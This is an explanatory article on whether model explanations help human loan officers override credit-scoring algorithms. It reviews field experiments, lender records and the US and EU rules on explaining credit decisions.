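Two field experiments have tested model explanations on people evaluating loan applications for a lender. In both, the explanations helped evaluators who also had a detailed file on the borrower. Other studies of working lenders measure what people add to a model's recommendations, but the researchers didn't vary the explanations. Those studies can show when overrides tend to help, but not whether an explanation led to the overrides.

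### A full file and the model's reasons

In *1 + 1 > 2?*, Lu and Zhang (2025) worked with a large Asian company that makes very small loans. They varied how much information evaluators had about each applicant, whether the evaluators worked with the machine, and whether it explained its recommendations.

Evaluators who had only a large file, or only an explanation, did no better than the machine alone. Those who had both significantly reduced the default rate. Lu and Zhang found that the combination led evaluators to rethink the case. They connected facts they had just noticed with others they had overlooked, some of which could correct the machine's mistakes.

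Suppose a model recommends refusing a shopkeeper because she applied to four other lenders last month. An evaluator can't do much with that reason if the shopkeeper's file is short. If the file is long but the model gives no reason, the evaluator has to read dozens of entries and may never connect the ones that matter. An evaluator with both the reason and a long file may notice that the four applications came in the same week as a large order from a new customer, so the shopkeeper was probably looking for money to buy stock, not to cover a loss.

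Evaluators can lower the default rate simply by refusing more applicants, so a lower rate alone doesn't prove that they judged better. Suppose the machine approves 800 people and 40 of them (5%) default. If an evaluator turns away 100 of the 800, including 15 future defaulters, the rate falls to 3.6%, but 85 good borrowers are denied loans. Lu and Zhang also found that evaluators' predictions became more accurate and that gaps between men and women shrank, so greater caution probably doesn't fully explain the lower default rate.

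The gender result matters because evaluators have their own biases. Tian Lu's summary of his research, *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, describes a separate study in which evaluators of very small loans favoured women, partly out of preference and partly because of their beliefs about repayment. Simulations suggested that removing either bias would have made lending fairer and raised the platform's profits.

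### When the model's reasons contradict each other

Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *The Power of Disagreement*, gave evaluators either limited or rich information about borrowers, and either showed or hid the algorithm's rationale. The evaluators first decided alone, then saw the algorithm's recommendation and made a final decision. People and the algorithm together did better than either alone in all four combinations, according to the summary in the *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*.

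According to Lu's summary, showing the rationale reduced this gain when information was limited and increased it when information was rich. The published abstract reports only that the gain varied, so the direction comes from Lu's summary. That direction is consistent with the result from the microloan company, but Lu and Zhang worked on both experiments, so the second does not independently confirm the first. This pattern may also help explain why explanations helped people so little in the online experiments, where they mostly judged short lists of facts.

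Evaluators who saw no rationale improved on the algorithm in the second experiment but not in the first. One possible reason is that the second experiment measured correct approvals and refusals, while the main result of the first concerned defaults.

Wang and colleagues found that evaluators were more likely to override the algorithm when it contradicted itself, and that these overrides were better timed. In an interview with ASU News, Lu described a contradiction as a case where the factors the model highlighted appeared inconsistent with one another.

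Suppose a model recommends refusing another shopkeeper and shows these main factors. The case is invented.

| Main factor | Value the model used | Effect on predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly sales | 12,000 yuan | Raises it a lot |
| Monthly payments to suppliers | 30,000 yuan | Lowers it a little |
| Late payments in the past year | None | Lowers it a little |

The file shows a shop with sales of 12,000 yuan a month paying its suppliers 30,000, which it couldn't keep doing. The evaluator looks through the rest of the file and finds that the shopkeeper opened a second payment account in March. The model counted only the sales through the first account, and the two accounts together show 41,000 yuan a month. The bank can correct the figure and run the model again.

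She needed both the rationale and the full file. The rationale gave her a specific reason to compare sales with supplier payments. When the two conflicted, the full file let her work out which figure was wrong instead of guessing.

A contradiction is a reason to check the file, but not necessarily to approve the loan. If the shopkeeper has only one account and a storeroom full of unsold stock, both figures are right and the refusal may be sound. Some contradictions come from the explanation method. When two features are closely correlated, for example, a chart may show one raising the risk and the other lowering it, even though their combined effect is sensible. A bank could check its past loans to see whether the model was wrong more often when its reasons conflicted. If so, software could flag such conflicts for the evaluator.

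### Better overrides, but not many more

Lu told ASU News that the algorithm was already highly accurate and that the gains came from a fairly small number of corrections. Too much disagreement with the algorithm made decisions worse. Showing evaluators its rationale didn't lead them to disagree substantially more often, but it made their overrides more selective. Collaboration between evaluators and the algorithm reduced wrongful refusals without significantly increasing the number of approved borrowers who later defaulted.

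Invented numbers show how these findings fit together. Suppose a model judges 1,000 applications and is wrong about 100.

| Evaluators | Overrides | Wrong recommendations corrected | Sound recommendations overturned | Change in correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't see the rationale | 40 | 22 | 18 | +4 |
| See the rationale | 42 | 30 | 12 | +18 |
| See the rationale and override freely | 150 | 55 | 95 | −40 |

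The first two groups override almost equally often, but the second chooses its cases better. A bank that monitored only the number of overrides would miss this difference. The third group corrects the most errors but still does worst, because once evaluators have dealt with the suspicious files, most of the remaining recommendations are sound, and overriding those adds errors.

Wang and colleagues also found that differences between how the evaluators and the algorithm made decisions led to more disagreement but not to better results. An evaluator who always gives more weight to income than the model does will often disagree with it, but that doesn't help her identify the files where income deserves more weight. The contradiction in the shopkeeper's file, by contrast, concerns a particular recommendation.

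The researchers controlled who saw the rationale, so the experiment is good evidence about the effect of showing it. But they didn't control which rationales contained contradictions. Contradictions may be more common in unusual files, where the model is more likely to be wrong anyway, so part of the benefit could come from evaluators recognising an unusual borrower.

Neither experiment compared a black box with a scorecard. An evaluator could find the same conflict on a scorecard that used both sales and supplier payments. But a short scorecard might use only one of them, and then the evaluator would see no conflict on the card.

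Lu and other colleagues have also tried changing how evaluators approach the task. In one field experiment with microloans, evaluators were told that they were the primary authority and the algorithm was there to assist them. They processed information more deeply and used the algorithm's recommendations more selectively, and their decisions were no worse. In another, evaluators who were encouraged to consider the borrower's perspective and circumstances made more accurate decisions. *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process* lists both studies as still under review. The results suggest that a bank could get more from an explanation by also making clear that the reviewer is responsible for the decision.

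### Soft information at a Chinese lender

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies a company in Zhejiang province that lends to small-business owners. Loan officers decided alone from 2016 to 2020, and a model decided alone from 2021 to mid-2023. Since then, officers have made the final decisions after seeing the model's recommendations. The company brought people back partly because regulators had capped its interest rates at 24%, so it could no longer make up for high risks by charging more. It also wanted to reach a broader group of clients, for whom soft information probably matters more.

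The model uses more than 20,000 variables and recommends whether to lend, how much, at what interest rate and for how long. The company then assigns the application to an officer at random. She spends about 30 minutes in an online meeting with the applicant and the employee who handled the application. After deciding, she has to record her reasons and any new information.

These notes give examples of soft information. One officer wrote that a borrower's debts had grown because of work on the family home, and that the work was now finished. Another recorded that a food-business owner's son was willing to help pay the interest. Officers also noted a business's prospects, explained lawsuits or unusual cash flows, and mentioned referrals from existing clients or acquaintances.

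The first note gives the cause of a figure that was probably already in the data. Loan officers worked in a similar way in *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions*. Liu (2022) found that a machine learning model processed recorded data much better than the officers did. The officers concentrated on a few striking figures, such as large jumps in cash flow, but used them as red flags to decide where to ask for more information. An explanation could direct their questions to less striking figures too.

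The officer also has to know whether the model has already used a fact. The *Introduction to the Special Issue* describes experiments by Balakrishnan and others in which people predicted demand with an algorithm's help. People tended to give the algorithm's advice the same weight whether or not they had useful information that it lacked, so they followed it too closely when they had such information and not closely enough when they didn't. Telling them which inputs the algorithm used reduced the problem. No officer could read a list of 20,000 variables, but a lender could let her search it for "family support" or "home renovation".

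Soft information can also lose its value. Lu and others had 59 professional evaluators judge 1,000 applications for very small loans and varied the share written with the help of a language model. When the share was 15% to 30%, evaluators approved more qualified borrowers without an increase in defaults. When it was 60% to 75%, the applications became too alike for evaluators to learn much from the writing. Evaluators made less effort and became more reluctant to approve, yet their lending results got worse. The experiment didn't test live interviews, which may be harder to polish than written statements.

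### What the officers added

Chen and colleagues examined 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. They compared the profit on each loan with their estimate of what the company would have earned by following the model. The average profit was 13,153 yuan under the officers' decisions and 12,109 yuan under the model's recommendations. The officers increased profit on about 57% of the loans and reduced it on about 43%, but the largest reductions were much bigger than the largest increases.

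Officers approved 27% more credit per loan than the model recommended, at lower interest rates and for longer periods, so their higher average profit doesn't show that they were better at spotting bad borrowers. The extra 34,899 yuan of credit brought in 1,044 yuan of extra profit, or about 3 yuan for every 100. Chen and colleagues discounted the payments at the rate Chinese banks charge each other. A small lender probably pays more to borrow, so the real gain may have been smaller or zero.

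The estimate also assumes that the model's loan terms would not have changed any borrower's likelihood of default. When the model recommended refusing a loan, Chen and colleagues assumed the company would have lent the money to someone else at the previous month's average interest rate, again with the same default risk. An officer therefore scores well mainly by lending more to people who repay and less to people who don't. The method can't show whether she prevented defaults. The company also recovered the principal of nearly every loan, so there were too few true losses to study.

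The table shows how much higher or lower the officers' contribution was under various conditions, in percentage points of the amount lent. For example, 0.46 means 460 yuan on a loan of 100,000 yuan.

| Condition | All of 2024 | January–June | July–December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes mention family support | +0.46 | +0.20 | +0.79 |
| Notes explain a lawsuit or unusual cash flow | +0.44 | +0.40 | +0.48 |
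| Notes are long | +0.37 | +0.26 | +0.48 |
| Notes discuss business prospects | +0.22 | +0.02 | +0.47 |
| Borrower came through a referral | +0.22 | +0.27 | +0.15 |
| Officer and borrower share a home town | −1.00 | −1.57 | −0.31 |
| Officer has approved fewer loans than colleagues | −0.70 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Employee handling the application is in a remote area | −0.60 | −0.88 | −0.20 |
| Borrower also has loans elsewhere | −1.47 | −1.32 | −1.72 |
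| Officer asks for data the model has already used | −0.48 | −0.35 | −0.74 |
| Decision falls close to a national holiday | −0.39 | −0.22 | −0.85 |
| Decision falls in the busiest hours | −0.23 | 0.00 | −0.60 |

All the full-year figures are statistically significant, but some of the half-year ones aren't. No single condition explained more than about 2.4% of the variation in the officers' contribution, even when combined with the month, the borrower's industry and the individual officer. A long note is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular override is right.

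Officers added more when a borrower came through a referral but less when they came from the same town as the borrower. An officer could learn about a borrower's character through either connection, but a shared home town may also make the officer too lenient.

### Tiredness, targets and distrust of the model

The company used a large screen in the meeting room to show each officer's progress in approving loans. Officers who had fallen behind their colleagues added less to profit, probably because they approved marginal borrowers to catch up. An explanation wouldn't remove the incentive to catch up.

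In July 2024, the company began explicitly judging officers on the quality of the loans they approved as well as the number. Afterwards, notes about family support and business prospects were associated with larger gains, and the losses linked to shared home towns became much smaller. But falling behind colleagues was associated with larger losses than before. So was deciding in the busiest hours, perhaps because having to worry about quality made those hours more tiring. This compares only the first and second halves of one year, so growing experience or a change in the economy could explain some of the differences.

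Chen and colleagues attribute some of the losses to algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it would help. One officer told them that more than ten years of experience gave the officers better judgement than the model. But the researchers measure aversion indirectly. Their first measure is whether a borrower has loans from other institutions. Such loans make the file more complex, so an officer could trust the model and still misjudge the borrower's debts.

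The second measure is whether an officer asked for data that the model had already processed. Asking for a bank statement can be a sign of distrust, but a careful officer would also ask for one to check a suspicious figure. A lender that discouraged these requests could let more data errors through. In an analysis that included all the conditions, the loss linked to these requests fell to 0.20 points and was no longer statistically significant.

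Many of the results also depend on how much borrowers would have drawn if given a smaller credit limit. Chen and colleagues normally assumed that a borrower offered half as much credit would have drawn half as much. When they instead assumed that borrowers would have drawn the same amount, up to the model's smaller limit, only one of the five measures of soft information remained significant at the 5% level. The losses linked to home towns, remote areas and falling behind colleagues became smaller but remained significant. The evidence that poor incentives reduce the value of overrides is therefore stronger than the evidence that soft information increases it.

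### Does a second look add information?

Lending Club used an algorithm to set each borrower's interest rate and had staff verify some borrowers, chosen at random. *Second Opinions* (Woo, Kim and Ryu, 2026) uses records from 2007 to 2020 to compare verified and unverified borrowers with identical credit profiles.

Verified borrowers paid significantly higher interest rates. The staff's adjustments also helped predict who would default, even after Woo and colleagues controlled for the algorithm's rate. Suppose the algorithm gives 200 people a rate of 12%, and staff raise it to 14% for 50 of them. If 10 of those 50 default and 15 of the other 150 do, the staff have picked out a group with twice the default rate of the others.

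The higher rate could itself have caused some defaults by making the loans harder to repay. To separate this effect from any risks the staff had recognised, Woo and colleagues used a shock to Lending Club's funding in 2016. They concluded that the adjustments mainly reflected those risks.

Woo and colleagues believe that staff interpreted the same information differently from the algorithm. Staff may instead have learned something new, since verification usually involves checking documents. If a payslip contradicts the stated income, for example, a lender could get the same benefit by feeding the corrected income into the model. Lending Club also verified some borrowers who weren't part of the random selection, and matching credit profiles may not remove every difference between them and unverified borrowers.

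Some of the increases may not have been justified. Woo and colleagues suggest that staff may also raise rates as a precaution, for instance because they expect more blame for a default than for overcharging a good borrower. A lender that rewards staff only for avoiding defaults could therefore get better predictions from them overall while some good borrowers pay too much.

Costello, Down and Mehta tested more directly whether people should be allowed to change a model's score. Their experiment involved 428 companies that offered trade credit, which gives customers time to pay for goods. All the companies received a machine-generated credit score, but only some could adjust it using their own judgement. According to Chen and colleagues, the companies that could adjust the score reduced their credit risk more on average, especially for privately owned customers without social media accounts.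 Public information about those customers is likely to be scarce, so a supplier's own knowledge should matter more.

The experiment randomly assigned who could adjust the score, so it is more convincing evidence of the effect of discretion than the Chinese loan records. But trade credit is usually short-term and carries no explicit interest, and a supplier may learn a lot from a customer's orders, while a bank officer has less information about a new applicant.

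### People against full automation

Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025), in *Rise of the Machines*, found that automated underwriting of car loans produced 10.2% higher profits and 6.8% lower default rates than human underwriting. If 10% of borrowers defaulted under human underwriting, about 9.3% would default under automation. An earlier version of the study reports a sample of 140,000 applications, randomly assigned to human or automated underwriting. Random assignment makes it unlikely that human underwriters got worse applicants.

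Human underwriters and machines did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. Human performance fell sharply as loans became riskier and more complex, while the machines' performance changed little. The gap was also larger where underwriters had more reason to act against the lender's interests. Chen and colleagues explain that human underwriters had an incentive to underprice loans to win business.

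This is strong evidence against leaving people to underwrite such loans alone, but not against having them review a model's decisions. Jansen and colleagues compared human underwriting with full automation and didn't test people who saw a model's recommendation and occasionally overrode it. An underwriter who does worse than a model on 1,000 loans might still recognise ten of its mistakes.

The results raise doubts about sending reviewers every complicated file. At the Chinese lender, too, officers added less when borrowers had debts elsewhere. People seem to be at a disadvantage when they must combine many recorded figures. They have a better chance when two figures conflict or when one phone call could supply a missing fact, so a lender could choose files for review on that basis.

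### Refused applicants and the causes of overrides

All 18,490 loans in the Chinese study were approved. The company says privacy law prevents it from keeping information about rejected applicants. It also told Chen and colleagues that officers rarely refused loans the model had recommended, so the missing applications should mostly be ones that both the officer and the model rejected. Chen and colleagues argue that leaving these out can't distort their results, because the officers added nothing to the model's decision there.

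That is reasonable for measuring profit relative to the model, but it hides one of the errors that matter most for control. If the model wrongly refuses an applicant and the officer agrees, the application disappears from the data. Suppose the model wrongly refuses 500 people and officers approve 50 of them. The records contain 50 successful overrides, the same as if the model had wrongly refused only 60 people and officers had approved 50.

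Wang and colleagues counted correct refusals as well as correct approvals, which requires some way of knowing whether refused applicants would have repaid. A lender can find out by lending to a random sample of the people it would normally refuse. If it would turn down 2,000 borderline applicants a year and lends to 100 of them, their repayments will give a rough idea of how many refusals would have been mistaken. The sample would have to be small, because some of these borrowers will default, which harms them as well as costing the lender money.

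An override can turn out well even if the explanation contributed nothing to it. Suppose a café owner tells a loan officer that roadworks reduced last year's takings. The officer then reads in the explanation that those takings lowered the café's score. She overrides the model and approves the loan, and the owner repays it. The lender's records show that she opened the explanation and that the override was good, but she would have made the same decision without reading the explanation.

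To measure the effect of explanations, the lender has to withhold them from a random group of officers. If officers make 36 good overrides per 1,000 files with explanations and 30 without, the explanations account for about six per 1,000, even if officers opened an explanation before each of the 36. The lender also has to count the harmful overrides in both groups.

### A trial in commercial banking

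Su (2025) registered a trial, *Humans + AI in Commercial Banking*, with 200 loan officers and 5,000 planned applications. Half the officers work without an AI assistant, and the other half use one of two versions that the researchers built by training general AI models on the bank's past lending data. The registration lists the trial as ongoing and gives no results. The officers were due to use the assistant until the end of September 2026, and the trial runs for a year after that.

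The researchers plan to record the officer's assessment, the assistant's assessment and the final decision. That should let them see when officers follow or ignore the assistant, and whether they are right to. The registered plan doesn't mention varying the explanations, so better decisions with the assistant wouldn't necessarily mean that its explanations had helped.

The trial may also be too small to detect a modest change in defaults. Suppose officers approve 60% of the applications and 3% of those borrowers default. Each half of the officers would then make about 1,500 loans, and 45 of those borrowers would default. Cutting that number to 36 would be worthwhile. But a difference of at least nine defaults would appear by chance in about a third of trials in which the assistant had no effect.

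## What the law requires lenders to explain, and what lenders say they understand

Laws on credit decisions mostly require lenders to explain a refusal to the applicant. The loan officer who reviews the application usually gets an explanation only if the lender chooses to provide one. The main exception is the European Union's AI Act, which will require lenders and their suppliers to equip the people who oversee credit-scoring systems. The table lists the main rules as they stand in late 2026.

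| Rule | Who gets an explanation | What they get | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation B, section 1002.9 (US) | Refused applicants | The specific main reasons | Now |
| SR 26-2, guidance on models (US) | Nobody in particular | Nothing is compulsory | Since April 2026 |
| SB 26-189 (Colorado) | People affected by certain automated decisions | An explanation, with rights to correct data and have a person review the decision | From 1 January 2027 |
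| General Data Protection Regulation (EU) | People who ask about certain automated decisions | How the system used their data | Now |
| Consumer Credit Directive (EU) | Applicants who ask | The logic of the assessment and its effect on the decision | From 20 November 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 14 (EU) | Staff who oversee the system | What they need to understand and override it | From 2 December 2027 |

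### Reasons for refusal in the United States

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating, and Regulation B implements it. Under section 1002.9 of the regulation, a lender has 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If the lender refuses her and gives reasons, they have to be specific. It isn't enough to say that her score was too low or that she didn't meet its internal standards.

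*Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) official commentary on the regulation, requires the lender to give reasons it actually considered or scored, and doesn't let it leave out a main reason because it looks odd. If the age of the applicant's car was a main reason, the letter has to list it, even if she can't see how it relates to repaying a loan. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her.

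Such a letter can help a reviewer indirectly when the data are wrong. An applicant who reads that the bank refused her because of a debt-collection account she never had can report the mistake. She is less likely to notice that the bank calculated her card use from a missing limit, because the bank doesn't have to give her the figure. The letter is little help in detecting an unsound rule, since the lender has to name the factor but not defend it. It also won't show that the lender overlooked a relevant fact, because it lists only factors the lender used.

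When a lender uses a credit score in refusing someone, a separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires it to disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one is the number of recent enquiries. This list doesn't satisfy Regulation B, but a reviewer would benefit from seeing it alongside the bank's own reasons for the refusal. If the bank's model uses a bureau score as a feature, those reasons may trace the refusal only to that score, while the key factors show which part of the credit file lowered it.

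Regulation B affects reviewers most directly when the score doesn't settle the case. The applicant who scored 612 fell in the band that her bank sends to an officer for review. If the officer refuses her, the commentary requires reasons from both the score and the review. If another applicant passes the scoring stage but the officer still refuses the loan, the reasons have to come from what the officer reviewed. To confirm a refusal in the band, an officer therefore needs reasons of her own, which may prompt her to open the file. She could still meet the requirement by looking at the factors the model listed and agreeing with them.

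Lenders do not have to explain approvals. A bank can notify an applicant of its approval simply by giving her the credit card, so section 1002.9 does not help an officer spot a loan that the bank should have refused.

Regulation B also covers business loans. Notice procedures differ for some of them, but Legal 500's *What AI Underwriting Means For Corporate Lenders* (2026) points out that whenever a lender owes a business a statement of reasons, the reasons must be specific, no matter how complex the model is.

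### The withdrawn circulars and the 2026 amendments

In 2022 the CFPB issued a circular on credit refusals based on complex algorithms. In a passage reproduced by the law firm Krieg DeVault, the bureau wrote that lenders could not excuse a failure to comply on the grounds that their technology was "too complicated or opaque to understand". In a second circular, in 2023, the bureau warned lenders not to pick a standard reason from its sample forms if it didn't describe the actual reason for the decision.

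The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* quotes the bureau as saying that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final", but that the bureau should not enforce or rely on the guidance.

The withdrawals did not change Regulation B, which the circulars only interpreted. The regulation still requires specific and accurate reasons and makes no exception for complex models, so a bank that uses boosted trees still has to work out why it refused someone. The bank has some freedom in how it does this, because the commentary doesn't require any single method and different explanation tools often name different features for the same refusal. With the circulars gone, the bureau is probably less likely to challenge a vague reason.

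The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), issued in April, leaves section 1002.9 unchanged but narrows the ban on discouraging applicants and restricts special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. For credit models, the most important change is the end of the "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a neutral-looking practice that put a protected group at a disadvantage without a legitimate justification. Now such a practice breaks the rule only if the lender uses a neutral criterion as a deliberate stand-in for a protected characteristic such as sex. The changes took effect on 21 July 2026, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*.

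Suppose a model marks down graduates of certain universities, most of whom are women. Under the old test, a bank had a legal reason to check whether those graduates defaulted more often, even if nobody had meant to disadvantage women. That check could expose an unsound rule that an officer would never discover from one file. The amendments weaken the incentive to check. Banks still have a reason to check for mortgages, because the Supreme Court has held that people can bring claims based on unequal effects under the Fair Housing Act. The new rule also may not last, since the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) reports a lawsuit in Washington that seeks to overturn it.

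The amended commentary also warns that unequal treatment could occur when a lender combines credit scoring with individual discretion. A bank that lets its officers override a model therefore has a legal as well as a business reason to record why they override it.

### US guidance on checking models

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, was issued jointly by three US banking regulators and replaces guidance from 2011. Its one mention of explainability concerns the specialists who validate a model. It suggests that for some models, "interpretability measures" or comparisons with other models may be more practical than evaluating the model's underlying theory.

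The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and the regulators won't criticise a bank for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law. They expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI, so it doesn't cover a language model that writes reasons for refusals. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, also rescinds the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models. The regulators plan to ask for information on how banks use AI.

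Even so, the checks in SR 26-2 are better than a refusal letter for finding unsound rules. One is to compare a model's predictions with what happened, which might show that borrowers with one collection account default less often than predicted. Another is a challenge by experts who have the knowledge, independence and standing to get the model changed. A loan officer rarely has that standing. But the guidance also describes feedback from a model's users as valuable, so an officer who keeps overriding refusals for the same reason could report the pattern to someone who can act on it.

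The guidance may not cover some of the rules that decide applications, because its definition of a model leaves out fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. A scorecard built with logistic regression should count as a model, but a manager's rule to refuse anyone with a collection account probably wouldn't, even though it could turn away more good applicants than a flaw in the scorecard would.

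Colorado's SB 26-189 may do more for an individual applicant. According to Legal 500, it will give people the right to get an explanation, correct their data and have a human review the decision when automated technology helps make important decisions about them, including lending decisions. An applicant could use a correction to give the reviewer evidence of an error, and the reviewer could then rerun the model. A federal credit notice can sometimes replace the state one. Colorado has published draft regulations, according to a September newsletter from the law firm Ballard Spahr, so the details may still change.

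### Two European rulings on credit scores

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people extra rights when an important decision about them is based solely on automated processing. They can contest the decision, have a person intervene, and ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has ruled twice on how these rights apply to credit scores.

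The first case began when a lender refused credit to a consumer in Germany because of a score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. According to Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, the consumer asked how the scoring worked and wanted the data erased. SCHUFA had only supplied the score, and the lender had made the decision, so a German court asked whether the GDPR's rules on automated decisions applied to the agency.

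In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. In a passage quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, the court noted that a poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases". It also reasoned that counting only the lender's final step as a decision would leave a gap in protection.

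Lenders probably can't avoid the test just by having an officer sign every refusal, because the test concerns how they use a score. But it can put banks with good reviewers at a disadvantage. If a bank's officers override an accurate model only when it is wrong, the bank is more likely to count as drawing strongly on the score than one whose officers override often and at random.

In the second case, a mobile phone provider refused a customer a contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), the customer wanted to understand the basis of the calculation and, if necessary, correct it. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet hadn't provided enough information. The court responsible for enforcing that decision wasn't sure what the company had to disclose, so it asked the CJEU.

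The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) requires a company to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied. The customer has to be able to tell which personal data the company used and how far different data would have changed the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. According to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025), a company that thinks the information includes a trade secret has to involve an authority or court, which weighs the competing interests.

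This is close to what a reviewer needs when the data are wrong. A SHAP chart alone may not meet the court's standard because, as with models A and B, it may not show whether a different figure would have reversed the refusal. A credit agency that can meet the standard for a customer could also send the explanation to the lender before the decision, when a loan officer could still use it. But the ruling concerns the customer's right to information and doesn't require the agency to show that its rule is sound.

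### The Consumer Credit Directive and the AI Act

The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive gives applicants a right to human intervention when a lender uses automated processing of personal data to assess their creditworthiness. An applicant can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. She can also give her point of view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision.

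Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, points out that this right covers more cases than the GDPR's because the assessment only has to involve automated processing. The directive therefore applies to a bank whose officers make the final decision, even if they often depart from the score.

The directive could help when the model left out relevant facts. Suppose a refused applicant has just moved from casual work to a permanent job and mentions this when she asks for a review. The reviewer needs to know whether the score already reflects the new job. But the directive gives the applicant a right to an explanation without specifying what the reviewer must see. A bank might comply by sending the applicant a clear letter while showing the reviewer only the score. The reviewer could then easily count the new job twice or ignore it.

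The AI Act treats systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 14 requires their suppliers to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand what the systems can and can't do, notice anomalies, stay aware of the risk of over-reliance, interpret the output and override it. Lenders must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

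These duties cover much of what control requires, including permission to override, but do less about incentives such as commission. They also don't guarantee that officers will catch more errors, even if a bank gives them SHAP charts and a training course. In the experiment by He and colleagues, explanations made people more likely to abandon correct answers. Testing whether officers catch planted errors would give better evidence that the bank's oversight works.

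Article 86 of the AI Act also gives people affected by a high-risk system a right to an explanation of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. This right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, so Górski concludes that the Consumer Credit Directive governs credit scoring instead. That conclusion is persuasive for ordinary consumer loans, but Article 86 might still matter for loans outside the directive, such as mortgages.

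### Is a justification better than an explanation?

Górski argues that applicants need a justification of the decision more than a technical explanation of the model. Developers created most explanation methods to find faults in their own models. A lender that gives an applicant the output of these methods can therefore formally comply with the law without telling her anything she can use. A list of the model's general weights could mislead her about what decided her case.

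He compares a bank using a credit score to a judge who consults an expert. The judge may agree with the expert but can't justify the judgment merely by saying that the expert decided. People expect the judge to give the facts, the relevant rules and an argument that connects them, not a record of which neurons fired.

An explanation of a refusal might read "debt-collection account: 9 points of added risk". A justification could give the date of the account, state the bank's policy of refusing people with such accounts, and add that 15% of borrowers with such accounts defaulted, compared with 5% of other borrowers. This would give a reviewer more to check, since she could look for the account in the file and ask whether the 15% holds for applicants with high incomes. Górski doesn't specifically ask for default rates, but without them a justification would do little to show that the rule is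 sound.

The main problem is that a bank can write a reasonable justification for almost any refusal. Górski separates how someone reached a decision from the reasons they give for it afterwards, and he expects those reasons to be persuasive. Suppose a model refuses an applicant because a stranger's collection account is on her file, but the bank justifies the refusal by her short time in her job. The job information is correct and the policy seems sensible, so a reviewer who checks only those won't find the stranger's account, and it stays on her file. Górski cites a US case in which the courts accepted the opacity of the COMPAS score because there was a separate rationale for the decision.

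Regulation B requires lenders to give their actual reasons for adverse credit decisions. A bank can test a justification by changing the fact it cites and running the model again to see whether the result changes. A justification is most useful when it is based on an accurate account of what the model did.

The *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* ruling answers part of Górski's complaint, since it rejects bare formulas. His proposal would still add something, because the ruling doesn't address whether the lender had good grounds for its rule. But he offers no evidence that people judge credit decisions better when they see a justification. The research he cites found that lawyers struggled to make sense of technical explanations, which doesn't show that justifications work. In the FCA experiment, people who saw the exact rule challenged fewer wrong refusals, and a persuasive argument for the rule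 might have made this worse. Górski suggests that language models could write the justifications with the help of logical rules, though he acknowledges that these models can present false information as fact.

### What lenders say they understand

A lender can't reliably explain a model that it doesn't understand. For *Artificial Intelligence in UK Financial Services* (2024), the Bank of England and the FCA surveyed 118 firms, of which 34% reported a "complete understanding" of the AI technologies they used and 46% a "partial understanding". Firms said they understood models from outside suppliers less well than those they built themselves. The sample included insurers and other firms as well as lenders, and the question covered all their AI, so the results don't show how many lenders understand their credit models.

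Schwartz and colleagues cite a finding by the European Banking Authority, an EU regulator, that 54.12% of European banks were using AI for credit scoring and creditworthiness assessment as of November 2024. The figure doesn't show how well the banks understood their models, how many applications the AI assessed, or whether the models were black boxes. It matches 46 banks out of 85, so the two decimal places may suggest more precision than the sample allows. Schwartz and colleagues note that logistic regression and similar models still dominate the estimation of default risk.

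Górski cites research on banks and supervisors that found banks tend to choose simpler models that are accurate enough. Their specialists can interpret these models, but the banks use the interpretations mainly to improve the models, not to explain decisions to customers.

Self-reported understanding is weak evidence. A firm answering its regulator has a reason to sound competent. The person who completes the survey may be a data scientist who understands a model that the firm's loan officers don't. "Complete understanding" could mean knowing how the algorithm works, which features matter most, or why it refused a particular person. People can also misjudge what they know, as participants who saw the algorithm's rule did in the FCA experiment.

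A regulator could instead test firms' understanding. It could choose ten applications that each lender had refused, change one figure in each, and ask the developers and loan officers separately whether the model would still refuse it. The lender would then run the model to check their answers. If the developers got nine right and the loan officers only five, which is no better than guessing, the lender could honestly report that it understood its model even though its loan officers did not.
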